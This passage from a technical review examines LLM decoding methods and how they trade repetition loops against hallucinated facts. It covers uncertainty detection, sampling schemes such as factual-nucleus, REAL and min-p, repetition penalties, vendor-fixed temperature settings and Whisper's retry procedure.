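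The decoding method can change what high entropy means. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) tested chain-of-thought decoding, which explores different reasoning paths. In programming tasks, the method raised semantic entropy by 29.4 percent, yet the resulting programs worked better. A task can have many correct programs, so variation between them doesn't necessarily indicate an error. Disagreement is a better sign of error when a question has only one correct answer, such as a person's birth year.

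A system can also use different settings for the answer it shows and the answers it uses for checking. For example, it could show the greedy answer and draw ten others at T = 1 in the background to measure disagreement. The reader would then avoid the errors that random draws add. So even if sampling helps with detection, that is not by itself a reason to show readers a sampled answer.

### Diversion decoding

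Diversion decoding tests an answer without random sampling. It starts from the greedy answer and tries to steer the model to a different one. Abdeen and colleagues expected a model to keep returning to a confident answer and to move away from a guess more easily.

The program submits the same question again and builds a second answer from the most probable tokens. Before it accepts a token, it completes the word and compares the text so far with the greedy answer, using measures of both meaning and spelling. If the two are too similar, it rejects the token and tries the next most probable one. It stops when it reaches the end of a different answer or runs out of candidates.

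When Abdeen and colleagues asked for the capital of France, the model kept answering "Paris" in new ways, adding introductory phrases and even using the spelling "Par-ee". When they asked which US state was the last to reintroduce alcohol after Prohibition, the greedy answer was Mississippi. After two rejections, the model switched to Utah, which suggested it was less certain.

The number of rejections is not enough to measure certainty, because a model may also resist by ending its answer early. The researchers therefore recorded six features, including the probabilities of the rejected tokens. They trained a classifier on 1,300 trivia questions to predict from these features whether the greedy answer was wrong, and tested it on 3,600 others. The results for two Llama 2 models were:

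| Method | AUROC, 7B | AUROC, 13B | Tokens generated, relative to one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the token predictions | 0.670 | 0.701 | 1 |
| Same, adjusted for length | 0.678 | 0.638 | 1 |
| Similarity of wording between draws | 0.644 | 0.617 | 10 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.719 | 0.721 | 10 |
| Diversion decoding | 0.747 | 0.785 | 3.6 |

Abdeen and colleagues thus achieved better detection than semantic entropy with roughly a third of the tokens. The 3.6 figure is a median, and some questions took many more tokens because the model kept returning to its first answer. Detection improved as they raised the limit on extra tokens, up to about nine times the length of the original answer. With a limit of five times that length, the AUROC was still about 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.78 for the larger one.

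The comparison gave diversion decoding an advantage because its classifier learned from labelled questions in the same collection as the test questions, while semantic entropy used no labels. Farquhar and colleagues had found that a trained detector became less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of question, and the new study did not test this for diversion decoding. The study also used only short factual questions and models from 2023. If a model has high confidence in a false answer, that answer should resist diversion just as a true one does.

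### False answers that stay the same

Sampling a model repeatedly cannot expose a false answer that appears in nearly every sample. Huang, Li and colleagues argue in *The Alignment Paradox*, a September 2026 preprint, that instruction tuning and related training make such answers much more common. They compared five base models with their tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions, using greedy decoding. They picked out the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95.

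By the main count, Mistral-7B gave 97 such answers before tuning and 1,366 after. Across the five pairs of models, the number rose by a factor of 10 to 35. Two experts read 500 of these answers and confirmed 98.6 percent as factual errors, so few of the individual cases are scoring mistakes.

To see whether the errors would persist, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 of them from the tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B models and drew ten new answers to each question. The reported persistence was:

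| Temperature | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 96.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 86.8% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 72.3% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 49.5% |

The preprint describes these percentages in two ways. The main text presents 68.4 percent as the share of errors that repeated draws reproduced, while the appendix presents it as the share of drawn answers that repeated the wrong name. The selection rule makes the first description more plausible, at least for short answers. If a three-token answer has an average token probability of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.86 (0.95³), so at least 86 percent of draws at T = 1 should repeat it. That is far more than the reported 44 or 50 percent, which make more sense if an error counted as persistent only when all or nearly all ten draws repeated it.

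Under either description, the percentages apply only to errors that Huang and colleagues selected for high confidence, and such answers are likely to recur. According to the preprint's counts, these errors make up about 9 to 14 percent of the two models' wrong answers, so the study doesn't show that 70 percent of all hallucinations survive resampling. Wrong answers with somewhat lower probabilities can persist too, but the researchers did not resample them.

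A higher temperature made the answers vary more but rarely produced the correct one. At T = 0.7, the correct answer appeared in about 7 percent of the resampled answers for Mistral and 6 percent for Qwen. Even at T = 1, agreement between the samples separated these errors from correct answers little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55 for Mistral and 0.53 for Qwen.

Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on tuned ones. This seems to conflict with the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues measured using only instruction-tuned models. The choice of answers may explain the difference. The appendix tests detectors only on answers with an average probability of at least 0.95, where right and wrong answers both vary little. Farquhar and colleagues tested answers at every level of confidence, including the uncertain ones that their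 method detects best.

The preprint also contradicts itself in several places. It reports 1,768 confident errors for the tuned Qwen3-8B in one table and 924 in another, apparently for the same questions. One table reports an AUROC of 0.516 for agreement between draws alongside other scores that only a perfect detector could achieve. The finding that some confident errors persist is plausible, but the exact figures need independent confirmation.

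An earlier study, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), supports the general finding with a different method. It looked for cases in which a model knew the answer but still gave a false one with high certainty. It kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in repeated attempts, with both greedy decoding and sampling, and then changed the text around them. In one version, a child asked for help with a school project. In another, two students were taking a test where guessing was better than leaving a question blank.

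Some of these changes led the model to give a wrong answer. The researchers measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token, that token's lead over the next most probable one, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers. Between 10 and 40 percent of the hallucinations still counted as certain. The problem was worse in instruction-tuned models. The first-token probability was at least 0.5 in about a fifth of Mistral's hallucinations before tuning, and at least 0.9 in about a fifth after it.

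The same questions often led to high-certainty errors in both versions. For Mistral on trivia questions, the sets of these errors, with certainty measured by first-token probability, overlapped by 28 percent, compared with 5 percent for randomly chosen hallucinations. The errors are therefore unlikely to be just noise. The models had answered these questions correctly in another context, so rewording a question might expose errors that repeated sampling from one prompt would not. Rewording would not expose a misconception that a model repeats however the question is asked.

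The model's internal values can also provide more information than its sampled answers. Ten samples will usually agree whether an answer has a probability of 0.96 or 0.999, but the probabilities differ. When Huang and colleagues tested confident answers, the entropy of the model's token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral and 0.73 for Qwen, well above the results for repeated sampling. In the published version of their paper, Simhi and colleagues report that existing methods work less well on high-certainty errors than on hallucinations in general, and that a method that reads the model's internal activity did better. Such methods require access to the model's internal values, whereas checking an outside source can expose a stable error without it.

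### One answer or ten

A chatbot's reader usually sees only one sampled answer. If that answer dates an event to 1921, the reader can't tell that most other samples would have said 1912. A system that draws ten samples can detect the disagreement without any information about the event. The claim by Ivgi and colleagues that hallucinations are harder to detect than repetition therefore applies more strongly to readers than to systems that can resample.

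Resampling works best on the errors that random sampling adds. Suppose a model gives the correct year a probability of 0.7 and each of three wrong years 0.1. A single draw at T = 1 is wrong 30 percent of the time, but the correct year will nearly always be the most common among ten draws, so the wrong ones will stand out. If the model instead gives a wrong year a probability of 0.97, all ten draws agree on that year about 74 percent of the time, and the system then has little more evidence of the error than the reader does.

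The extra samples help readers only if the system acts on them, for example by withholding an uncertain answer, adding a warning or looking for a source. Each of these measures also affects some correct answers. A stricter threshold lets fewer errors through but makes the system decline more questions it could have answered correctly.

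## Decoding methods designed to avoid both faults

A detector can flag a loop or a doubtful fact only after the model has written it. Several research groups have instead tried to design decoding methods that avoid both. Experiments on base models suggest that reducing repetition does not always mean producing more false statements. Factual-nucleus sampling and REAL sampling both did better than ordinary nucleus sampling on automatic tests of accuracy without making the text more repetitive. No known experiment shows the same for a current chatbot, because the newer studies described here measured at most one of the two faults.

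A new method should at least do better than a mixture of old ones. If a system used beam search for half of its requests and top-k sampling for the rest, its average repetition and accuracy would lie halfway between those of the two methods. On a plot of accuracy against repetition, other proportions would give every point on the straight line between them. A new method that falls on this line offers only a different tradeoff between repetition and accuracy. To improve on the mixtures, it must lie above the line, where it is more accurate than a mixture that repeats itself equally often.

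### Delayed beam search and n-gram blocking

In the 2019 fact-checking experiment, beam search was the most accurate method and also the most repetitive. Massarelli and colleagues tried to keep its accuracy but reduce the repetition with delayed beam search, which samples the first few tokens of each sentence and completes it with beam search. Sampling one token from the 100 most likely was enough. A different first word leads to a different sentence, while beam search still chooses most of the names and dates. When they sampled more tokens, the number of true sentences fell towards that of top-k sampling.

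They also tested beam search with n-gram blocking, which forbids the model to write the same run of n tokens twice. They tried values of n from 3 to 20, and 20 worked best. Small values made the text less accurate because they forced the model into less likely wording. With n = 3, for example, an article on American politics could use the phrase "the United States" only once.

| Decoding method | Distinct 4-grams | Supported (software) | Repeated sentences (human) | Supported (human) | Distinct true facts per 100 sentences (human) |
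|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 143.5 | 70.2% | 16.0% | 41.4% | 20.1 |
| Delayed beam search | 112.1 | 79.0% | 25.0% | 50.2% | 23.3 |
| Beam search, 20-gram blocking | 92.0 | 83.4% | 31.6% | 56.9% | 19.7 |
| Beam search | 59.5 | 84.5% | 38.7% | 64.6% | 20.1 |

"Supported" is again the share of verified sentences that Wikipedia supports. By the software's count, both new methods beat a mixture of top-k and beam search. A mixture with 112 distinct 4-grams would give about 75.5 percent supported sentences, compared with 79.0 percent for delayed beam search. Blocking has a similar lead of about 4 points.

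This lead disappears in the human results, where both methods lie almost exactly on the line between top-k and beam search. A mixture of top-k and beam search output with 25 percent repeated sentences would have 50.6 percent supported sentences, and delayed beam search had 50.2 percent. For blocking, the corresponding figures are 57.3 and 56.9 percent.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how each test measured repetition. Massarelli and colleagues noticed that blocking often led the model to change a few words without changing a sentence's meaning. Changing one word in every 20 tokens is enough to satisfy the rule. The new wording counts as new text in a 4-gram measure, but a human reader recognises the repeated statement.

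Delayed beam search had one advantage over any mixture of top-k and beam search, which was that it produced about three more distinct true facts per 100 sentences than either method alone. It also beat greedy decoding on all three human measures. These results are modest because they come from only 200 openings.

### Factual-nucleus sampling

Lee and colleagues also kept the randomness near the start of each sentence, but they did so within nucleus sampling. They give the example of a sentence that begins "Samuel Witwer's father is". Nothing in it is false yet, and many continuations are grammatical, but few of them are true. The model completed the sentence with "a Lutheran minister", which was an invention. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore shrinks the nucleus as a sentence goes on:

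pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

Here pₜ is the threshold for the t-th token of the sentence, p is the starting value, λ is the factor by which it shrinks at each token, and ω is a floor. After a full stop, the threshold returns to p. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.7, the first five tokens get these thresholds:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p × λᵗ⁻¹ | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.590 |
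| Threshold used | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

With a floor of 0.3 instead, the threshold would keep falling until the twelfth token. The floor prevents long sentences from ending in what is nearly greedy decoding. Lee and colleagues tested both floors on their base model with 1.3 billion parameters, using true openings:

| Decoding method | Entity error | Entailed | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
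| Greedy decoding | 39.9% | 12.9% | 33.1% |
| Factual-nucleus, ω = 0.3 | 42.1% | 10.1% | 7.1% |
| Factual-nucleus, ω = 0.7 | 46.2% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.2% |

A mixture of greedy decoding and nucleus sampling with 7.1 percent repetition would have an entity error of about 49.8 percent, clearly worse than the 42.1 percent for factual-nucleus sampling. Lee and colleagues also compared factual-nucleus sampling with ordinary nucleus sampling at lower values of p, down to 0.3, and it always made fewer entity errors at the same level of repetition. This is good evidence that decoders can improve on the usual trade-off, although the method still produced more repetition than nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 and more errors than greedy decoding.

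This test has its usual weaknesses, but checking only the first sentence is less of a problem here than in other comparisons because the threshold follows the same schedule in every sentence.

The schedule also relies on facts coming late in a sentence. In a sentence that begins "In 1912", the model chooses the year while the nucleus is still wide. The full stop in an abbreviation such as "Dr." may also reset the threshold just before the model writes a name. Chang and colleagues add that the assumption about word order may fail in other languages.

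The method may help current chat models less, because ordinary nucleus sampling in these models often keeps only about two tokens, leaving little for a smaller threshold to remove.

### REAL sampling and contrastive methods

Chang and colleagues compare predicting the name of a film's screenwriter with predicting the first word of a new sentence. The model may spread its probability equally widely in both cases, but a film has only a few credited screenwriters, while a new sentence can begin in many ways. A decoder that uses only the probabilities cannot distinguish these cases.

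REAL sampling tries to separate them by comparing models of different sizes. Larger models tend to be more certain about the next token, so their predictions have lower entropy. If entropy falls steeply with size, a bigger model would probably know the answer. If it hardly falls, the choice is open for any model. Chang and colleagues fit a curve to the entropies of Pythia models of several sizes and extend it to an imaginary model of infinite size. The decoder then sets the nucleus threshold at each token:

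p = exp(−(e − e∞) / T)

Here e is the entropy of the model in use, e∞ is the estimated entropy of the infinite model, and T is a setting that controls variety and is separate from the usual temperature. Suppose T = 2. At the start of a sentence, the two entropies might differ by 0.2, which gives p = 0.90. At the screenwriter's name, they might differ by 2, which gives p = 0.37 and removes most of the guesses.

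Running a family of models for every token would be slow, so Chang and colleagues trained a small model with 70 million parameters to predict the curve from the text. The training needed no labels for true and false statements. They concede that a model this small cannot store how many screenwriters each film has. It learned rougher patterns, such as a higher risk at the first token of a name.

They tested the method on the same openings as Lee and colleagues, mostly with a Pythia model of 6.9 billion parameters. For each decoder, they combined the two accuracy scores into one number and compared it with a diversity score, which rose with variety between continuations and fell with repetition. All nine existing samplers they examined became less accurate as diversity increased, and most did not consistently beat nucleus sampling. REAL sampling was more accurate than nucleus sampling at every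 level of diversity. It also improved results with OPT, a model from another family, even though the small predictor had been trained using only Pythia models.

The gain grew when Chang and colleagues added contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that a large model rates as much more probable than a small one does. Suppose the large model gives the year 1912 a probability of 0.4 and 1900 a probability of 0.3, while the small model gives them 0.05 and 0.3. The large model alone favours 1912 only slightly. Contrastive decoding favours it strongly, because its probability is eight times higher in the large model, while that of 1900 is the same in both. The comparison also included DoLa, a related method that contrasts layers within a single model and so needs no second model.

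According to the automatic scores, REAL sampling with contrastive decoding was more accurate than greedy decoding and more diverse than nucleus sampling with p = 0.5. People then compared the next sentences that several methods wrote for 100 true openings, with two judgements per pair:

| Comparison | First more factual | Tie | Second more factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL against nucleus (p = 0.6) | 26% | 53.5% | 20.5% |
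| Contrastive against nucleus (p = 0.6) | 31% | 49.5% | 19.5% |
| REAL + contrastive against nucleus (p = 0.6) | 35.5% | 43% | 21.5% |
| REAL + contrastive against contrastive | 23.5% | 53.5% | 23% |

In the human test, contrastive decoding beat nucleus sampling on factuality, with or without REAL sampling, and both differences were statistically significant. REAL sampling alone had a smaller lead that could be due to chance, and adding it to contrastive decoding made almost no difference to factuality. The workers still rated REAL sampling better overall than nucleus sampling. The test therefore supports contrastive decoding more strongly than REAL sampling. It covered only single sentences, which are too short to reveal most loops.

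### Repetition and frequency penalties

Some of the reader studies suppressed repetition with a repetition or frequency penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens already used. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) found that both kinds have trouble with long texts from reasoning models. A repetition penalty is the same whether a token has appeared twice or a thousand times. If it is weak, loops survive, and if it is strong, the model can no longer use spaces and full stops normally. A frequency penalty grows each time a token is used, so common tokens are penalized heavily in a long text. At a strength of 0.3, a comma that has appeared 50 times loses 15 points from its score, which divides its odds against an unused token by about 3.3 million. With this setting and greedy decoding, QwQ-32B repeated one token until the penalty became too high, then switched to repeating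 another.

Ginart and colleagues designed a penalty based on the compression method behind ZIP files. At each step, the decoder calculates how much each possible next token would add to the length of the compressed text. A token that continues a long, recent copy adds very little, so it gets the lowest adjustment, while a token that has not appeared in the last 512 tokens gets the highest. The decoder ignores anything further back, so common words do not stay penalized.

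In tests of QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME problems and GPQA science questions, almost no answers looped with the new penalty, even under greedy decoding, and accuracy did not fall. With the ordinary repetition penalty, up to about 4 percent of answers still looped at low temperatures. The new penalty slowed a 32-billion-parameter model by only 0.03 percent. It may fail when a user wants repetition, such as the letter "a" a hundred times.

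This result shows that greedy decoding does not have to loop in reasoning models. The tests scored only the final answers, so they did not measure whether the models made more false statements before reaching them.

In principle, a penalty can turn a repetition into an invention without any random draw. In the earlier committee example, the model gives repeating a name a probability of 0.2 and each of 20 new names 0.04. If each name is a single token, a penalty that subtracts more than 1.6 points from the repeated name's score makes that name less likely than any new one. Greedy decoding then writes a new name, which is wrong 19 times out of 20. The compression penalty can have the same effect, since it gives the largest bonus to tokens that have not appeared recently. At the strength Ginart and colleagues used, this bonus can multiply a new token's odds by about 15 relative to a token that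 continues a long copy.

None of these studies counted false statements with and without a penalty, so the size of this effect is unknown. The closest evidence is that accuracy fell when Massarelli and colleagues blocked short n-grams. A penalty does not cause this harm if the next most likely option is a true statement, the end of the answer or an admission of ignorance.

*Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (2026) proposes penalising a token only when it has occurred more often than expected by chance. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had become stuck in repetition, the share of repeated 2-grams fell from 0.073 to nearly 0. The method is meant to repair models that have already collapsed, and a lower repetition count does not show whether the new text is true.

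### Min-p and the dispute over its evidence

Min-p sampling sets its cut-off relative to the probability of the most likely token. With a setting of 0.1, it keeps every token that is at least a tenth as likely as the top one. The cut-off is 0.06 if the top token has a probability of 0.6, and 0.005 if it has a probability of 0.05. In the 2024 paper *Turning Up the Heat*, Minh Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p gives better and more varied text than other samplers, especially at high temperatures. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, selected the paper for an oral presentation in 2025.

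Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and rejected the claim. The original study asked people to rate three samplers but left out the scores for plain temperature sampling, a third of the data. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with each rival at three temperatures, min-p was significantly better in 5 of 12 comparisons. Some significant results can arise by chance across 12 tests, and only one remained after correcting for this. The original researchers then ran a new human study, in which min-p again led in some conditions, but only at high temperatures, where people rated all the text lower than at more ordinary settings.

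Schaeffer and colleagues also tested nine models, in base and instruction-tuned versions, on school mathematics problems. They tried 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 and up to six further settings per sampler. A sampler tested with more settings has more chances of scoring high by luck, so they compared the samplers' best results from equal numbers of settings. Min-p was about as good as the others. After the original researchers objected to the prompt format, Schaeffer's team repeated the test with another format, and min-p scored higher for 2 of 12 models.

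They say their conclusion is limited to the evidence in the original paper and tests based on its code, and that new evidence could change it. Roush and colleagues' 2026 benchmarks also support that conclusion.

The dispute provides little evidence about the trade-off between repetition and hallucination. Participants in the original human study rated quality and diversity, and the mathematics test scored final answers. Neither counted repetitive loops or false statements. Min-p can remove nonsense at high temperatures, but if 20 invented names are equally likely, it keeps all of them.

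### Token-Guard, a decoder that checks itself

Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, added checks to the decoding process itself and tested them on two newer instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Their decoder works on three levels:

1. It scores each candidate token by combining the token's probability with how closely the model's internal representation of it matches that of the text so far. Tokens that score below 0.4 drop out.
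2. It groups the remaining tokens into segments and scores each one, partly on how well it fits the input. It accepts scores of 0.75 or more and discards those below 0.55. In between, it rewrites the weakest token and its two neighbours, up to three times.
3. It combines segments into complete answers and checks whether they fit together. If no answer passes after two rounds, it returns "cannot answer".

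Most of the tests supplied a passage and a question about it. In one passage, the American football player Frank Gore ran for 148 yards in the first half and scored on a 61-yard run. The question was how many yards he scored in that half. Token-Guard gave the expected answer, 61, while two of the rival decoders gave 148 and others gave the response that the passage did not contain the answer.

The main measure was F1, which reflects how many words an answer shares with a reference answer and ranges from 0 to 100. Token-Guard raised the average F1 over seven test sets from 28.3 to 51.0 for Llama and from 44.3 to 54.0 for Qwen. The best rival decoders reached 34.7 for Llama and 45.8 for Qwen.

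These are large gains, but word overlap is only an indirect measure of hallucination. Part of the gain comes from prompt instructions to rely on the passage and answer in a fixed format. On two test sets, removing those instructions lowered the average F1 from 56.2 to 43.9. Removing the token scores lowered it to 37.3.

It is also unclear how well the token score detects falsehoods. Similarity to the earlier text makes up 60 percent of the score and probability 40 percent. A token with a similarity of 0.7 therefore scores at least 0.42 and passes, however improbable it is. A wrong name that fits the subject could easily pass. The formula may even favour repetition, since repeated words are likely to resemble the earlier text, and the reported measures of word overlap do not test for loops. Zhu and colleagues explain the smaller gains on medical questions by noting that the method cannot supply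 knowledge the model lacks.

### Training as the remedy

Lee and colleagues tested better decoding and further training on the same models, and the results suggest that further training can help more than better decoding. They trained the models further on Wikipedia, putting the article's title in front of each sentence so that a sentence such as "He served as a senator" came with its subject's name. They also trained the models only on the second half of each sentence, where they expected most of the facts to be.

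| Model and decoding method | Extra training | Entity error | Entailed | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, factual-nucleus (ω = 0.3) | No | 42.1% | 10.1% | 7.1% |
| 1.3 billion, factual-nucleus (ω = 0.3) | Yes | 23.6% | 17.4% | 14.4% |
| 530 billion, nucleus (p = 0.9) | No | 33.3% | 11.8% | 0.1% |
| 530 billion, nucleus (p = 0.9) | Yes | 18.3% | 19.3% | 0.1% |
| 530 billion, factual-nucleus (ω = 0.3) | Yes | 14.5% | 25.5% | 0.2% |

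After the training, the smaller model made far fewer entity errors but repeated itself twice as often. In the largest model, the error under ordinary nucleus sampling fell by nearly half and repetition stayed at 0.1 percent. Both were lower than under greedy decoding before the training, when the error was 20.9 percent and the model repeated itself in 16 percent of cases. Greedy decoding still did better on entailment, with 31.9 percent.

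More Wikipedia text alone was not enough, because the smaller model hardly improved when the researchers left out both changes. The titles may have helped partly by keeping the model on its subject, which lowers the entity error even if the number of false statements stays the same. The training also made the largest model's continuations of the same opening more alike.

Unlikelihood training, introduced in 2019, aims to reduce repetition by teaching a model to give lower probabilities to tokens that already appear in the text. Massarelli and colleagues mention it as a possible complement to better decoding but did not test it.

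Reinforcement learning can also penalise repetition, but *HAPO* (2025) shows that this can reduce accuracy. The method trains reasoning models to give shorter solutions by rewarding correct and concise answers. In one experiment, the researchers also subtracted from the reward the share of tokens in repeated runs of three. The solutions became shorter still, but accuracy fell by about a further 5, 8 and 9 percent on three mathematics tests. The researchers suspect that the penalty was too strong and that longer runs would work better. Runs of three tokens recur in almost any proof, so penalising them also discourages necessary steps.

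Despite such setbacks, training seems to have reduced loops. Ginart and colleagues wrote in 2025 that leading chat models largely no longer needed a repetition penalty, even under greedy decoding, and they credited better training. Open reasoning models still looped at low temperatures.

Training a model to decline could reduce both faults, because a model that has run out of facts could then write something other than a repetition or a guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose a scoring rule that deducts points for wrong answers, which would directly reward declining. Roig's document tests offer some indirect evidence that such training can work, because two models that found facts equally well had fabrication rates of 3 and 50 percent, perhaps because of their training. Testing the idea would require training two versions of one model, with and without a reward for declining, and counting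 each version's loops and false statements at several temperatures.

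## Settings and retries in deployed systems

Language models still sometimes get stuck in repetition loops, so developers who deploy models have to plan for them. Some recommend or impose a temperature at which loops are rare. Others automatically check each output and rerun the request if the check fails. Both approaches usually produce a fluent answer in place of a loop, but the answer may be false.

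### Recommended temperatures

Pipis and colleagues note in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that most providers of reasoning models recommend a temperature high enough to avoid looping, citing the download pages of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, used the providers' recommended temperatures of 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B and 1.0 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. Qwen3's developers also warn against greedy decoding when the model reasons, because it can cause endless repetition.

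Google's older advice involves much less randomness. *Generate content with the Gemini API* suggests raising the temperature to at least 0.1 if a model "enters infinite generation". A temperature of 0.1 raises each probability to the tenth power before rescaling, so it helps only when another token is almost as likely as the top one. A token that was 95 percent as likely as the top token becomes about 60 percent as likely (0.95¹⁰), but one that was half as likely becomes only about 0.1 percent as likely. This setting could therefore break a loop in which the model only slightly favors the repeated tokens, but it would do almost nothing once self-reinforcement has made those tokens nearly certain.

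Google changed its advice for Gemini 3, released in November 2025. The *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended the default temperature of 1.0 and warned that lower values could cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. In the forum post *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, one programmer complained that the model made many unrequested changes to code at 1.0. One complaint cannot show that a lower temperature would have helped, but it illustrates why a programmer might accept a higher risk of loops in exchange for more predictable edits.

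### From advice to fixed settings

In *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, Google advised developers to remove temperature, top-p and top-k from all requests to Gemini 3 models, explaining that it had optimised the models' reasoning for the default settings. Google ignores all three parameters from Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards, and it plans to reject requests that contain them in future generations of models.

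Google also stopped supporting frequency and presence penalties, the usual remedies for repetition, in Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. A request to either model that sets one of these penalties returns an error.

According to Anthropic's reference page for its Ruby library, models released after Claude Opus 4.6 accept only 1.0 as the temperature. They also reject any top-k value and any top-p value below 0.99. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that old code that sets these parameters can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026.

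OpenAI restricted the temperature setting earlier, though less completely. According to its documentation from late 2025, developers could set a temperature for GPT-5.2 only with reasoning switched off. OpenAI may have changed this rule for later models.

| Model | Temperature |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B | User's choice, 0.6 recommended |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User's choice, 1.0 recommended |
| Gemini 3 (November 2025) | User's choice, 1.0 strongly recommended |
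| Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash | Google ignores the user's value |
| Claude models after Opus 4.6 | Anthropic accepts only 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | User's choice only with reasoning off |

A company may fix the temperature at 1.0 and still alter the model's probabilities before sampling. Google writes in its *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.5 Flash* that the model "manages its own sampling", without explaining how. Claude and Gemini could cut off unlikely tokens, or vary the randomness within an answer, without users knowing.

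Anthropic may also have a reason unrelated to loops for controlling sampling. In November 2026 it announced that text from several Claude models carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-written. Many watermarks work by slightly changing which token the system draws, so custom sampling settings could interfere with them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts non-default temperatures, and text it writes with non-default sampling settings might lack the watermark. Anthropic has not given this as its reason for fixing the temperature.

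### What users can no longer do

Users of these models can no longer request greedy decoding, even for tasks where it would be more accurate. Greedy decoding would also make answers nearly repeatable, although Google and Anthropic both warn that some variation remains at T = 0.

Google suggests other ways to make output more predictable. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, it recommends a system instruction, which is a set of rules sent with each request. Its *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* recommends adjusting how long the model reasons and supplying a schema, which specifies the format of the answer. These methods can narrow the range of likely answers, but the system still draws at random from those that remain. A schema can also make fabrication worse. In Usman's tests, required fields led most models to invent an answer every time, so developers who use a schema should include an option for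 missing information and check that the model selects it.

The restrictions also limit how a program can recover from a loop. Programs used to be able to cut off the repeated part of an answer and ask the model to continue from the last good sentence. Google now rejects requests that end with text presented as the model's own, and such requests can also fail on Claude Haiku 5.5. The program must instead restart the answer, and it cannot raise the temperature when it does.

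Developers who raise the temperature on each retry may not notice if a model ignores the setting. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, explains in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. A program that retries at temperatures of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 would run without an error, but all its attempts would use the same settings. The retries could still succeed, because each is a new random draw.

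Independent researchers cannot repeat the temperature tests on these models, so only the companies can measure how their sampling choices affect loops and false statements.

Users can still set the maximum length of an answer, which limits the cost of a loop. Gemini 3.6 Flash can write about 65,000 tokens per request at $7.50 per million, so a loop that runs to the limit costs about 49 cents. On Gemini 4 models, Google's software library automatically continues answers that reach the limit for one request, up to 1,048,576 tokens in total. A loop could run 16 times as long unless the developer sets a lower maximum.

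### How Whisper retries

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, has code to manage the trade-off between repetitive loops and random errors. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford et al., 2022) describes the procedure. Whisper transcribes a recording in windows of up to 30 seconds, and its decoder generates the transcript one token at a time, as a chatbot generates an answer.

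The first attempt at each window uses T = 0. The program then runs two checks:

- It compresses the text in the way a ZIP program would. If the original is more than 2.4 times as long as the compressed version, the text is probably repetitive.
- It averages the logarithms of the token probabilities. If the average is below −1, the model found its own text improbable. An average of −1 corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 0.37 per token.

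If the text fails either check, Whisper retries at T = 0.2, then 0.4, and so on up to 1.0, and accepts the first attempt that passes both. The published code makes an exception for silence. If the model gives a probability above 0.6 that the window contains no speech, and the text is also improbable, the program stops retrying and leaves the window blank.

If all six attempts fail and the window does not count as silent, the code keeps the last attempt, sampled at T = 1. The procedure therefore never marks a passage as one Whisper could not transcribe. To limit the spread of errors, the code does not use text sampled at a temperature above 0.5 as context for the next window.

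Suppose Whisper's first attempt at a noisy audio window repeats "thank you very much" thirty times, and the compression check rejects it. The retry at T = 0.2 loops again. At T = 0.4, Whisper writes a normal sentence about a doctor's appointment with an average log probability of −0.7. This sentence passes both the compression and log-probability checks, even if nobody mentioned a doctor.

The probability check provides some protection. Whisper's probabilities depend on the sound as well as on the preceding words, so a sentence that does not match the audio should receive a lower score. But a phrase can also be probable because phrases like it were common in the training data, and neither check compares the finished sentence with the recording.

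### Invented phrases in transcripts

In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues examined Whisper's transcripts of recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained entire phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers judged 38 percent of these invented passages harmful, for example because they described violence or made false claims about people.

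Invented sentences were more common for speakers whose recordings had longer stretches without speech. This suggests that silence is a cause, since a decoder trained to transcribe speech may fill the gap with plausible text. Koenecke and colleagues did not test whether the invented sentences came from first attempts or from retries.

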